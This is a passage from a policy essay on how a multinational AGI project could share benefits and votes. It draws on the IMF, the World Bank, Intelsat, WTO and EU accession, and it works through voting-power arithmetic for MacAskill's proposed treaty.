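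Many governments already want more than access. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. Industrial policy or national pride probably motivates some of this spending, so the figures don't show how much governments would pay for independence alone.

### Whether outputs would be enough

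The usual reply is that most people need what AI can produce, not the AI itself. A mother whose child has malaria wants a cure, and model weights would not help her. Most countries already do well with foreign medicines, aircraft and phones. If weights could also help a terrorist, a project that shared only finished products might do more for human welfare than one that shared everything.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh provide some support for the view that sharing outputs is enough, because they treat the claim to benefit from a technology and the claim to a say in governing it as separate. A project that gave away cures without giving anyone a vote could satisfy the first claim. But they do not argue that outputs are enough, and they think the second claim is probably justified too.

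There is a strong case for sharing outputs that a country can keep using, such as a vaccine recipe, an improved variety of wheat or a design for a cheap water filter. Most of these would be no use as weapons. They reduce dependence a little and add almost no danger, so even a very cautious project could share them widely.

The case for sharing only outputs is much weaker for services. Scientists need to find a cure for malaria only once, but teachers, doctors and grid operators have to work every day. If AI took over their jobs, most of its value would come from continuous use, which the project could not deliver as a finished product. A country that received only outputs would either go without these services or buy them through an API and remain as dependent as before.

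Promises to share outputs have often failed. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) recall that developing countries have supplied genetic material for research but usually haven't received the resulting medicines in return. This shows that recipients need promises they can enforce, but not that those countries would also have needed the laboratories if the medicines had arrived. Wiaterek and Snoeij also warn that AI sharing may itself come to resemble dependency.

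An outputs-only bargain would also leave the project to decide which problems its AI worked on. Dementia is a growing worry in rich countries, whose voters would want a treatment soon. Sleeping sickness mostly affects poor people in rural Africa, who could not pay much for a treatment, so their governments would have to hope that the project's members cared about the disease. A vote on research priorities would give those governments some influence without giving anyone a dangerous model.

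## Does a junior seat give real influence? The IMF, the World Bank and Intelsat

A vote on an AGI project's research priorities would help a country only if it could change the result. Small members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, and the World Bank, which lends for development, have had votes since the 1940s. Both institutions give richer members more votes, as MacAskill's plan does. Intelsat, the satellite consortium he modelled his plan on, did the same.

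### How the IMF counts votes

Each of the IMF's 191 members has a quota, an amount of money based mainly on the size and openness of its economy. The quota determines what the country pays in and how much it can normally borrow. A country gets one vote for every 100,000 units of quota, measured in the IMF's own unit of account, plus an equal share of the "basic votes", which make up 5.502 percent of all votes. Tuvalu has about 1,480 votes, nearly all of them basic. The United States has 831,401, or 16.5 percent of the total.

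The IMF approves loans by simple majority, so the United States cannot formally veto one. But changing quotas, expelling a member or amending the founding articles requires 85 percent of the votes, and an amendment also needs the consent of three-fifths of the members. The United States is the only country with more than 15 percent of the votes, so it is the only one that can block these decisions by itself. The members of the European Union together hold about a quarter of the votes and the ten BRICS countries almost 17 percent, so either group could also block a change by voting together. But blocking only preserves the present shares, which is little use to countries that want larger ones.

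A board of 25 directors handles the IMF's daily business, so most members do not cast their own votes. A director who represents several countries has to cast all their votes the same way. Ireland, for example, shares a director with Canada and several Caribbean states. In 2024 the IMF added a third director for Sub-Saharan Africa (Bretton Woods Project, 2024), but this did not increase the region's votes.

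### The reforms of 2010 and 2023

In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a package that doubled quotas and changed how members divided them. The table shows the votes of eight members before and after it.

| Member | Before the 2010 package | After it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.7% | 16.5% |
| Japan | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| China | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Germany | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Britain | 4.3% | 4.0% |
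| India | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Brazil | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Nigeria | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The IMF called this a "major realignment", but Nordquist and Christoph (2024), writing for the Atlantic Council, think the relative allocation did not change significantly. China's share rose a lot, but the combined share of developing countries rose only from about 42 percent to 45 percent. Nigeria lost more than a quarter of its share, although the reform was meant to give poorer countries more of a voice.

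The package also took five years to come into force. Three-fifths of the members, with 85 percent of the votes, had to accept it. The US Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and it took effect in January 2016. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* records that 149 members with 94.04 percent of the votes had accepted by then, a share that would have been less than 80 percent without the United States.

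The next successful review ended in December 2023, when governors with 92.86 percent of the votes approved a 50 percent increase in every member's quota (IMF, 2023). Because every quota would rise by the same percentage, no member's share would change. Even this increase needs the consent of members with 85 percent of the quotas, and the US Congress has not approved it. In October 2026, members again promised to speed it up, PressAfrik's *Dette, conflits et choc de prix* (2026) reported. The G-24 (2026), which represents developing countries at the IMF and World Bank, also wants the increase completed, because its members may need to borrow.

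IMF members have scaled back a plan to redistribute votes. In 2024 they promised to develop "possible approaches" to it by June 2025. They then postponed the work to spring 2026 and reduced it to a set of principles (Bretton Woods Project, 2025), which they endorsed on schedule as a guide for future discussions. Brazil wants a real redistribution, but *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026) explains that the countries with the most votes do not want to give any up. Japan still has slightly more votes than China, whose economy is several times larger.

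The new principles also call for an open, merit-based choice of the IMF's managing director. By custom the job has always gone to a European, while the United States picks the president of the World Bank. Ekeghe (2026), in *How Quiet Reform May Reshape IMF’s Leadership Selection Process*, cites analysts who see the wording as a breakthrough because every member agreed to it. The wording doesn't oblige European members to support anyone else's candidate.

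One argument for weighted votes is that if borrowers could outvote lenders, the countries that supply most of the money might stop supplying it. The United States could make the same argument about an AGI project if it paid half the cost. This justifies giving a large contributor more votes, but not leaving its share of the votes almost unchanged as other economies overtake it.

### The World Bank

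The World Bank changed its voting shares twice in the same period. In 2010 it raised the share of developing and former communist countries from about 44 percent to 47 percent, and China's from 2.8 percent to 4.4 percent. The political economists Jakob Vestergaard and Robert Wade objected that the Bank's list of developing countries included some rich ones. Counting only low- and middle-income countries, they found a rise from about 35 percent to 38 percent. In 2018 the Bank raised China's share to 5.7 percent as part of a capital increase. The United States stayed just below 16 percent both times and kept its veto over changes to the Bank's articles, which also need 85 percent of the vote.

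Another review was under way in October 2025. The British development minister, Chapman (2025), told the other members in *World Bank Group and International Monetary Fund 2025, Development Committee plenary* that 24 low-income countries held 1.4 percent of the shares and the six largest shareholders held 40 percent. She asked for concrete proposals by the following spring. A year later China still had about 6 percent of the shares, less than half of what the Bank's own formula suggests, according to a Center for Global Development report described in The Business Times' *China’s funding of development institutions up sharply*. American and other Western officials had slowed the changes, arguing that members did not agree and that China was not transparent enough.

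### Influence that does not appear in the votes

Researchers have looked for American influence on lending decisions by studying the UN Security Council. Ten of its fifteen members are temporary and serve for two years. Countries win these seats mostly for reasons unrelated to needing a loan, so if lending to a country rises during its term, politics is a likely explanation. In *Global Horse Trading* (2009), Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland examined 191 countries between 1951 and 2004 and found that temporary members were more likely to be in an IMF program. In another study, of 157 countries between 1970 and 2004, they found that temporary members received more World Bank projects, although their loans were no larger.

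Countries on the Security Council also got easier terms on IMF loans. Dreher and his colleagues later compared up to 314 IMF loan programs in 101 countries between 1992 and 2008, and found that Council members had about 30 percent fewer conditions to meet. The most plausible reason is that the IMF's main shareholders wanted these countries' votes at the UN, although nobody has a record of the bargains. A government confident enough to campaign for a Council seat may also negotiate better.

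Votes in the UN General Assembly show a similar pattern. Strom Thacker's *The High Politics of IMF Lending* (1999) studied 87 developing countries from 1985 to 1994 and found that governments that moved towards the American position on important votes were more likely to get an IMF loan. Dreher and Sturm (2012) studied the reverse effect in 188 countries and found that those with certain IMF and World Bank loans voted with the G7 more often. A country that abstained at the UN to protect its supply of AI would be behaving much like these borrowers, all of which had a vote in the institution lending to them.

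In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone tries to explain how a country with a sixth of the votes gets so much of what it wants. He argues that international organizations have two sets of rules. The formal rules share power fairly widely and govern routine business. Informal customs let the most powerful state take over when it cares a great deal about the outcome. Other members accept this because the organization would be worth much less to them if that state left. The powerful state holds back most of the time because constant interference would drive them away.

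The IMF's board rarely takes a formal vote, because the managing director usually brings it only proposals that will pass. The staff consult the US Treasury before drafting these proposals. Stone also found, in a study of African borrowers in the 1990s, that countries with close ties to the United States, Britain or France returned to good standing faster after breaking the terms of their loans. In a famous case, the IMF approved a loan of about $10 billion to Russia in March 1996, three months before an election that President Yeltsin seemed likely to lose. Washington strongly supported the loan.

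Recent events at the two institutions fit Stone's account reasonably well. In 2026 the World Bank dropped its target of devoting 45 percent of its lending to projects that help with climate change. The US Treasury secretary had demanded the change and France had opposed it, according to The Nation's *World Bank drops climate lending target amid US pressure*. In October the United States wanted IMF members to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, in a joint statement. The members settled on "advanced intelligence technologies", according to The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks*. The smaller members could refuse a change of wording, but Washington presumably cared less about that than about the Bank's lending.

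Under MacAskill's proposal for an AGI project, the United States would decide routine matters alone but need wider support for major ones. If Stone's theory is right, the United States would press junior members hardest on those major decisions, where their votes are supposed to protect them.

### Why a rival helps

In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), Phillip Lipscy argues that institutions redistribute power sooner when dissatisfied members can go elsewhere. The World Bank has many competitors, including regional development banks and national aid agencies. Few other institutions can lend to a country in the middle of a financial crisis, so dissatisfied members have less leverage over the IMF.

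The IMF and the World Bank are a good comparison because they have almost the same members and similar voting rules. As its economy grew, Japan became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984 but did not reach joint second place at the IMF until the early 1990s. China's experience supports the theory less well, because China has about 6 percent of the votes at both institutions, well below its share of the world economy.

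China had the money to start a rival bank. It proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2013, and 57 countries became founding members, including Britain, Germany and France, even though Washington had urged its allies to stay out. The US Congress approved the 2010 IMF reforms a few weeks before the new bank opened in January 2016. Competition may have helped persuade Congress, but the Obama administration had been asking for the reforms for years, and they passed as part of a much larger budget deal. The new bank gave China about 26 percent of the votes and required 75 percent for major decisions, so China can veto them, as the United States can at the IMF.

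A single AGI project would resemble the IMF more than the World Bank, because members would have promised not to train frontier models elsewhere. By Lipscy's reasoning, a dissatisfied member would have to wait a long time for more votes.

### How Intelsat's members got better terms

Intelsat changed much more than the IMF has. When the interim agreements created it in 1964, the United States had about 60 percent of the votes. Forethought explains that Intelsat based votes on expected use of the satellites, measured by international telephone traffic. Long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, also counted, which raised the American share. New members could receive no more than 17 percent of the votes in total, which kept the United States above 50.5 percent no matter how many joined.

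The United States could not decide everything alone in Intelsat. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus 12.5 percent of the vote from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 percent, so the United States also needed the support of at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell from 12.5 to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch but could not stop it if the other three sided with the United States. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

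COMSAT, a private company created by Congress, cast the American votes and managed the whole system. European governments accepted this because the agreements were temporary. They expected their own technology to improve, and insisted on a conference in 1969 to negotiate permanent terms. American negotiators expected the conference to weaken their position and tried to delay it as long as they could.

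After a two-year conference, members settled the definitive agreements in May 1971, which came into force in February 1973. The agreements capped the American share at 40 percent regardless of use, and management passed from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. A new assembly gave each country one vote, although a board with weighted votes still ran the business. The agreements also set out a procedure for members that wanted satellite systems of their own, which the interim terms had not allowed. As other countries used the satellites more, the American share fell to about a quarter by the 1980s.

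Besides votes, Intelsat's junior members received satellite service, a return on their investment, and free access to inventions and technical data, although American arms-export rules kept some military technology from them. They could own the earth stations on their territory. Their companies could win contracts in proportion to their countries' investment, but only if they matched their competitors on price and quality, and in the early years most of the work went to American firms. Intelsat also had to charge all customers the same prices, so when competition in rich countries later forced it to charge less there, poor countries paid less too.

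The United States also used its control of rocket launches to protect Intelsat's monopoly. In the early 1970s France and Germany had built two communications satellites, called Symphonie, but had no rocket that could launch them. The United States agreed to launch them only if they were used for experiments and did not compete with Intelsat. France and Germany were voting members of Intelsat, but they still could not put their satellites into commercial service. Europe responded by developing its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

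Intelsat supports the case for joining early on poor terms, provided the agreement has an end date, as MacAskill's does. But Europe was catching up when it renegotiated, and the ban on frontier training would stop junior members from catching up. Forethought acknowledges that if American dominance grew over time, the United States might be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. It also notes that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. The Netherlands, with its chipmaking machines, might therefore get better terms in a second negotiation, while New Zealand would have little to bargain with.

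### Who could decide what in MacAskill's project

Forethought's plan gives the United States 52 percent of the votes, enough to pass or defeat any ordinary measure alone. On these matters, the other members' 48 percent lets them speak but gives them no power. The eight other founders share 15 percent of the votes, an average of just under 1.9 percent each. Another 10 percent is reserved for countries in good standing, and 23 percent is for other investors.

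Major decisions, such as when to release a model or its weights, need two-thirds of the votes (66.67 percent), so the United States would need another 14.67 points. The nine founders together have 67 percent, a third of a point more than required. If they agree, the other countries, with 33 percent, can neither pass a decision nor block one. But if a junior founder with an average share of the votes joined the other countries, they would have 34.9 percent and could block a decision.

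In MacAskill's summary, six of the nine founders must also agree to a major decision, so any four could block one. That would give Canada or Japan substantial power. However, his draft treaty omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes.

The draft also does not specify whether the non-voting shares that companies buy count towards the total when members calculate two-thirds, or whether countries that receive equity for being in good standing may vote with it. The table shows how much this matters if there is no founders' test.

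| Shares without votes | Do they count towards the total? | US share of the total | What the US needs to pass a major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 52% | Another 14.67 points |
| 10 points | No | 57.8% | Another 8 points |
| 22 points | No | 66.7% | Nobody else |
| 33 points | No | 77.6% | Nobody else |
| 33 points | Yes | 52% | All eight junior founders |

If 22 points or more went uncounted, the United States could pass every major decision alone. This could happen on the project's first day, because MacAskill wants to sell the 23 percent in stages. Before the first sale, the United States would own 52 of the 77 points in existence, or 67.5 percent, and could amend the treaty before any other investor arrived. If instead the 33 points counted towards the total but nobody could vote with them, every junior founder with more than a third of a point would have a veto. A single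 sentence in the treaty could therefore give a country like New Zealand a veto instead of no power, without changing its equity.

Political scientists distinguish a member's vote share from its *voting power*, meaning how often its vote changes the result. If three shareholders own 49, 49 and 2 percent of a company and decisions need a majority, any two can pass a motion, so the one with 2 percent has as much power as the others. The Banzhaf index, a common measure of voting power, counts the combinations of other members' votes in which one member's vote decides the outcome. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) studies how the size of the required majority affects members' power at the IMF.

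The same method works for MacAskill's project. Suppose every share carries a vote, each junior founder has an equal stake, and all the countries outside the founding group vote together. There are then ten voters, and for each one, the other nine can vote yes or no in 512 ways. The table shows in how many of these that voter's vote would decide the outcome.

| Voter | Share of votes | Decisive with two-thirds of votes only | Decisive if six founders must also agree |
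|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 257 of 512 | 94 of 512 |
| Each junior founder | 1.9% | 1 of 512 | 36 of 512 |
| All other countries, as one bloc | 33% | 255 of 512 | 92 of 512 |

Without the founders' test, a junior founder's vote is decisive only when the United States and the other seven junior founders are in favor and the outside bloc is against. With the test, it is also decisive when the United States, the bloc and exactly four of the other seven junior founders are in favor. If Canada doubled its equity to 3.75 percent by buying shares from the bloc, it would be decisive in 8 cases without the test, compared with 36 if the treaty included the test and Canada bought no shares.

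The bloc's 33 percent makes it almost as powerful as the United States in this calculation, but only because all its countries vote together. If they did not, many would have too few votes to matter. The index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely, although Australia and Britain would often agree with the United States. It also ignores pressure from outside the meeting. Canada sends most of its exports to the United States, so its government might vote for a decision it disliked to avoid a tariff. A secret ballot for the founders' test would make it harder for Washington to punish one government for its vote.

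## Could a state decline to join? The record of accession to economic clubs

A government that expected its vote to count for little might prefer to stay out of an AGI project. None of the plans would force it to sign, but if the country's main trading partners had already joined, staying out might cost more than it could afford. Governments have faced similar choices about the World Trade Organization and the European Union.

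### Joining a club one would have voted against

In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber explained how a group of states can, without making threats, get others to join an arrangement they dislike. He called this "go-it-alone power". If the group gains by going ahead without the others, its decision ends the status quo they preferred, and they can then only join or be left out.

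Suppose two large countries plan a trade club, and a smaller neighbor sells most of its exports to them. The numbers represent how well off each side is.

| Situation | The two founders together | The neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| No club | 200 | 100 |
| The club forms and the neighbor stays out | 220 | 70 |
| The club forms and the neighbor joins | 235 | 85 |

If the neighbor stays out, it loses 30, because the founders now buy from each other many of the goods they used to buy from it. Joining recovers half of that loss, so it joins and ends up 15 worse off than before the club existed. It would have voted against creating the club, but the founders do not need its vote, since they get 220 even if the neighbor stays out. If going ahead alone had left them with 190, the neighbor could have stopped the club by refusing to join.

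Hard bargaining over entry terms would not fully protect the neighbor. Its entry raises the combined total from 290 to 320, a gain of 30 that the example splits equally. The neighbor would need the whole gain just to get back to 100.

The main example in Gruber's *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999) is NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Gruber argues that the Mexican and Canadian governments "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" it but joined without anybody bullying them. Canada's earlier agreement with the United States, in force since 1989, gave investors a reason to prefer Canada to Mexico. Mexico asked for its own agreement in 1990, and Canada then joined the talks so that the other two would not settle the terms without it.

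It is hard to know what these governments would have preferred if no other state had acted first. Mexico had been cutting its tariffs since the mid-1980s, so it may have wanted an agreement anyway. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance praises Gruber's insight into why states join such institutions but disputes his explanation of why states now form fewer alliances against strong states.

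### What a signature shows about consent

The neighbor's signature shows only that it prefers 85 inside the club to 70 outside, not that it wanted the club to exist. Similarly, a woman may buy a car because her village lost its bus service after most other residents bought cars. She chose the car freely, but we can't infer that she is glad the bus is gone.

Her neighbors did not wrong her, though, and a trade club may not wrong the countries it leaves behind, since nobody owes a foreign exporter its customers. In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with what would normally happen, or what morality would lead people to expect. By this test, two countries that lower tariffs between themselves and invite a third to join are making an offer, but it becomes a threat if they also agree to stop buying the third country's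 goods until it signs.

International law would not help a state that signed under economic pressure. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained by the threat or use of force. Some developing countries wanted this rule to cover economic pressure too, but Western governments objected, and the conference that adopted the convention condemned such pressure only in a separate declaration.

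### What newcomers to the WTO accepted

Under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, more than 60 former colonies and similar territories could join by sending a notification, without making reforms. Since the WTO began in 1995, an applicant has had to negotiate with a working party open to any member. The applicant describes its trade laws, answers members' questions and changes the laws they object to. In practice the WTO admits members by consensus, so one member can hold up an application, as Georgia did with Russia's until 2011.

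*Committing to Grow* (Brotto, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) counts the commitments countries made when they joined the WTO. Countries that joined by 2000 made 25 on average, and those that joined later made 51. China made 82 and Russia 163. The average applicant waited 9.3 years. These counts are only a rough measure of unequal treatment, because many commitments repeat rules that bind all members, and some give the newcomer extra time to comply.

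China's terms are a clearer case of unequal treatment. According to *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the WTO Legal System* (Qin, 2003), earlier newcomers signed a standard text of no more than two pages. China's ran to 11 pages, plus nine annexes and 143 paragraphs from the working party's report. China took on duties that the general rules do not impose, including some on judicial review, foreign investment and its economic system. The WTO's founding agreement allowed this because it says only that a country may join "on terms to be agreed".

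Under one of these terms, other members could restrict Chinese imports that disrupted their markets by meeting an easier test than the usual one. The United States did so in 2009, putting a 35 percent tariff on Chinese tires. China also promised to give up most export taxes, although the general rules let older members keep theirs. That promise contributed to China's defeat in disputes over raw materials in 2012 and rare earths in 2014.

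Before China joined, some WTO members called demands of this kind an abuse of economic power and warned against creating two classes of member. *The WTO-Plus Obligations* argues in response that every accession is a separate negotiation, so terms naturally differ, and that a legal system has to develop. This explains why terms differ among newcomers, but not why the older members did not have to accept the same rules.

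Vanuatu's case shows how much timing could matter. Its neighbors Fiji and Solomon Islands joined the GATT in 1993 and 1994 as former colonies, without having to reform. Vanuatu applied in 1995 and had to negotiate. Its terms were ready in 2001, but the government asked for more time just before ministers could approve them, amid worries about opening its services to foreign companies. It later resumed negotiations and joined in August 2012. Vanuatu could wait because its main trading partners kept buying from it, some under special schemes for poor countries. It still had to make commitments that Fiji never did.

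### What EU candidates gave up and gained

Eight formerly communist countries joined the EU in 2004. In *National Interests, State Power, and EU Enlargement*, Moravcsik and Vachudova explain that such candidates accepted unequal terms because the countries that gain most from an agreement are usually the most eager for it, and so concede the most. The combined economy of the next ten applicants was only 3 to 5 percent the size of the existing members', and they needed the EU's market far more than the EU needed theirs.

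Candidates had to adopt all existing EU law and could not negotiate its content. They also had to meet standards for protecting ethnic minorities that the existing members had never set for themselves. Their farmers would at first receive lower subsidies, and the EU capped its payments to each new member at 4 percent of that country's output. Their citizens might have to wait seven years for the right to work anywhere in the EU.

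Moravcsik and Vachudova think the bargain was still clearly worthwhile. They cite a forecast that the new members would eventually gain between €23 billion and €50 billion, compared with about €10 billion for the existing members. Many of the reforms, such as an independent civil service and better supervision of banks, were useful in themselves. Brotto and colleagues report a later estimate that income per person in the new members was 32 percent higher in 2019 than it would have been without entry. Polish voters approved membership in 2003 with 77 percent in favor. After joining, members could also use their votes to win back money, as Britain did in 1975.

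Fear of exclusion still influenced the candidates. Moravcsik and Vachudova describe the costs of being left behind while others joined as "potentially catastrophic". But they distinguish these costs from threats of sanctions or force, which they consider essentially unknown in EU bargaining, and they criticize Gruber for conflating the two. To illustrate the EU's case, a country's payoff might be 100 before enlargement, 90 if it is left out and 130 if it joins. Such a country would be under pressure to join, but it would also have voted for the club, because joining leaves it better off than before.

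### How far the gains answer Gruber

Latecomers to the WTO seem to have gained too. China's exports grew more than fivefold between 2001 and 2008. Brotto and colleagues estimate that applicants' economies grew 1.5 percentage points a year faster during their negotiations than they otherwise would have. One of the four researchers works for the WTO. The estimate passes only a weak test of statistical significance, and the effect of the negotiations is difficult to separate from many applicants' recovery from the collapse of communism.

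Studies of this kind estimate how a country that joined would have done if it had stayed out. In the earlier example, they would measure the 15 that the neighbor gains by joining and might report it as a success, although the club has left the neighbor worse off. They therefore do not refute Gruber. That would require estimating how the country would have done if the club had never formed, which is much harder. Poland's gains look large enough that the club is very unlikely to have left it worse off, but this is much less certain for Vanuatu.

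### Norway's partial membership

Norwegians voted against joining the EU in 1972 and 1994. Since 1994 Norway has belonged to the European Economic Area, which gives it access to the single market. In return, it must apply the market's rules, including new ones as the EU adopts them. A government-appointed committee estimated in 2012 that Norway had taken on about three-quarters of EU law. Norwegian experts can comment on early drafts, but Norway has no vote when EU ministers and the European Parliament decide. It also pays hundreds of millions of euros a year towards projects in poorer EU countries.

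Norway can formally refuse a new EU rule, but the EU can then suspend part of the agreement. In 2011 Norway's government announced that it would refuse a directive on postal services, but the next government dropped the objection in 2013. Partial membership also does not fully protect Norway's exports. In November 2025 the EU restricted imports of certain alloys used in steelmaking and did not exempt Norway, a major producer.

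Even so, most Norwegians have so far preferred this arrangement. Norway keeps control of its fish stocks and farm policy, two of the main reasons voters gave for staying out, and it is one of the richest countries in the world. It negotiated its terms together with six other countries, including Sweden and Switzerland. The seven got their own court to hear disputes about how they applied the rules, but not the share in EU decisions that they wanted.

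### Waiting and joining as a bloc

Waiting worked less well for Britain, which joined in 1973, after the founders had designed the budget and the farm subsidies to suit themselves. It paid in more than it received, although it was not especially rich by European standards. Forming a bloc does not always work either. In 2009 Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan announced that they would apply to the WTO as a single customs union, but they went back to separate applications within months, after members objected that there was no precedent.

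A club can also break up a bloc by offering better terms to the first countries that defect. Suppose staying out is worth 90 to each of six countries if they all refuse, but only 80 once two have joined. The club could offer 92 to the first two and 85 to the others, who would then have little reason to hold out. If the six could have trusted one another to refuse, each would have kept 90. This is a problem for Forethought's advice that democratic countries other than the United States form a coalition before negotiating over an AGI project. Its suggested threats include withholding chipmaking equipment, closing markets to American AI, and starting a rival project. These threats would be much less convincing if Washington had already reached a separate deal with the Netherlands.

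### Two ways to refuse an AGI club

A country could decline a seat in the AGI project but accept the ban on frontier training, which would leave it in good standing under Forethought's plan. Its position would resemble Norway's, but with much less access and far less wealth to fall back on. It would lose less by declining if membership would have given it almost no influence anyway.

While Vanuatu stayed outside the WTO, it could still sell beef and copra abroad. Refusing the ban would be far more expensive, because the country would lose AI-related trade, which might eventually mean most trade.

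Gruber's theory fits the decision to take a seat in the project better than the decision to accept a ban on training frontier models. The founders could build AGI without Kenya's money or vote, so Kenya could not stop them by staying out. But their safety case fails if a strong outsider such as China keeps training frontier models, so China could hold out for compensation. The club would rely on punishment to make weaker countries comply with the ban. Cutting off trade that would otherwise have continued looks like a threat by Nozick's test.

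Supporters of the ban can reply that no country has a right to endanger everyone else. If frontier training could cause a catastrophe, punishing a country that does it is more like an embargo on a state that builds nuclear weapons illegally. This is a good defense of penalties for training, but it does not justify the penalties MAGIC would impose on a country that trains nothing and only refuses to sign. Forethought's conduct-based standard would not penalize that country.

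Supporters may also object that the 100 in the example is no longer available. If the United States would otherwise build AGI alone and leave other countries with 60, a club that leaves them with 85 is an improvement. This argument is reasonable if Washington would in fact go ahead alone. But Washington makes that decision, so its power to build AGI alone creates the bad alternative that makes its offer look attractive.

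### Whether delay would cost more than in trade clubs

Suppose a country outside a trade club grows by 3 percent a year and the members grow by 4.5 percent, the difference Brotto and colleagues estimate. If their economies start at the same size, each member's will be 16 percent larger than the outsider's after ten years. If AI instead raised the members' growth to 10 percent while the outsider stayed at 3 percent, the gap would be 39 percent after five years and 93 percent after ten. The AI figures are invented, and they apply to a country shut out of the technology. An outsider in good standing could buy some of it and would fall behind more slowly.

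A country that gained API access after ten years could easily catch up in some ways. It could use the current model on the first day without having bought any earlier ones, much as people in many poor countries got mobile phones without having had a landline. Its firms would still need time to reorganize around AI, as firms elsewhere had done years earlier.

Influence over the project would be harder to recover. Forethought proposes giving seats on the board of governors only to countries with more than 1 percent of the investment. A 1 percent stake would cost $10 billion if a country bought it when the project was worth $1 trillion, and $100 billion if the project was worth $10 trillion.

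If the project became a world government in practice, outsiders would also lose their ability to bargain at some point. Until then, they could threaten to withhold parts for chipmaking. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought concedes that such threats are less likely to work against a consortium, which might include the entire chip supply chain. A joint project could therefore be harder for outsiders to resist than a purely American one.

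If AI progresses quickly, delaying accession would probably hurt a state more than it did in trade clubs. If progress is slow and open models stay useful, a cautious government could safely wait to see whether the project kept its promises.

### Fixing the entry terms in advance

Entry terms usually get worse over time when existing members can rewrite them for each applicant. In the first example, the neighbor gets 85 if it joins at once. If it waits until staying out is worth only 40, and nothing else has changed, an equal split of the gain from joining would give it 70. A club that had promised every applicant the original terms would still have to offer 85.

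The WTO has done something like this for its poorest applicants. In 2012 members agreed on benchmarks for the tariffs that the least developed countries would have to accept, such as an average ceiling of 50 percent on farm goods. The benchmarks limit what members can demand on tariffs, but members can still ask for other reforms.

An AGI project's treaty could go further by forbidding any obligation on newcomers that founders did not also accept, and by reserving shares for latecomers at the founding price plus interest. Without the interest, every country might wait to see whether the project succeeded before paying for it. The treaty could also guarantee continued trade with countries while they considered joining, provided they trained no frontier models. Founders could undo these guarantees if they could amend the treaty by themselves, so changes to the entry terms should also need the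 consent of countries outside the founding group.

Fixed terms would prevent the founders from profiting by making others wait, but would not compensate a country that preferred the world without the club. To give such countries a real choice, the treaty could take effect only after, say, 60 states outside the founding group had ratified it. The founders could not proceed alone under the treaty, and would have to offer terms that many outsiders preferred to having no project. But ratification might take years, and the United States could respond by abandoning the treaty and building AGI by itself.
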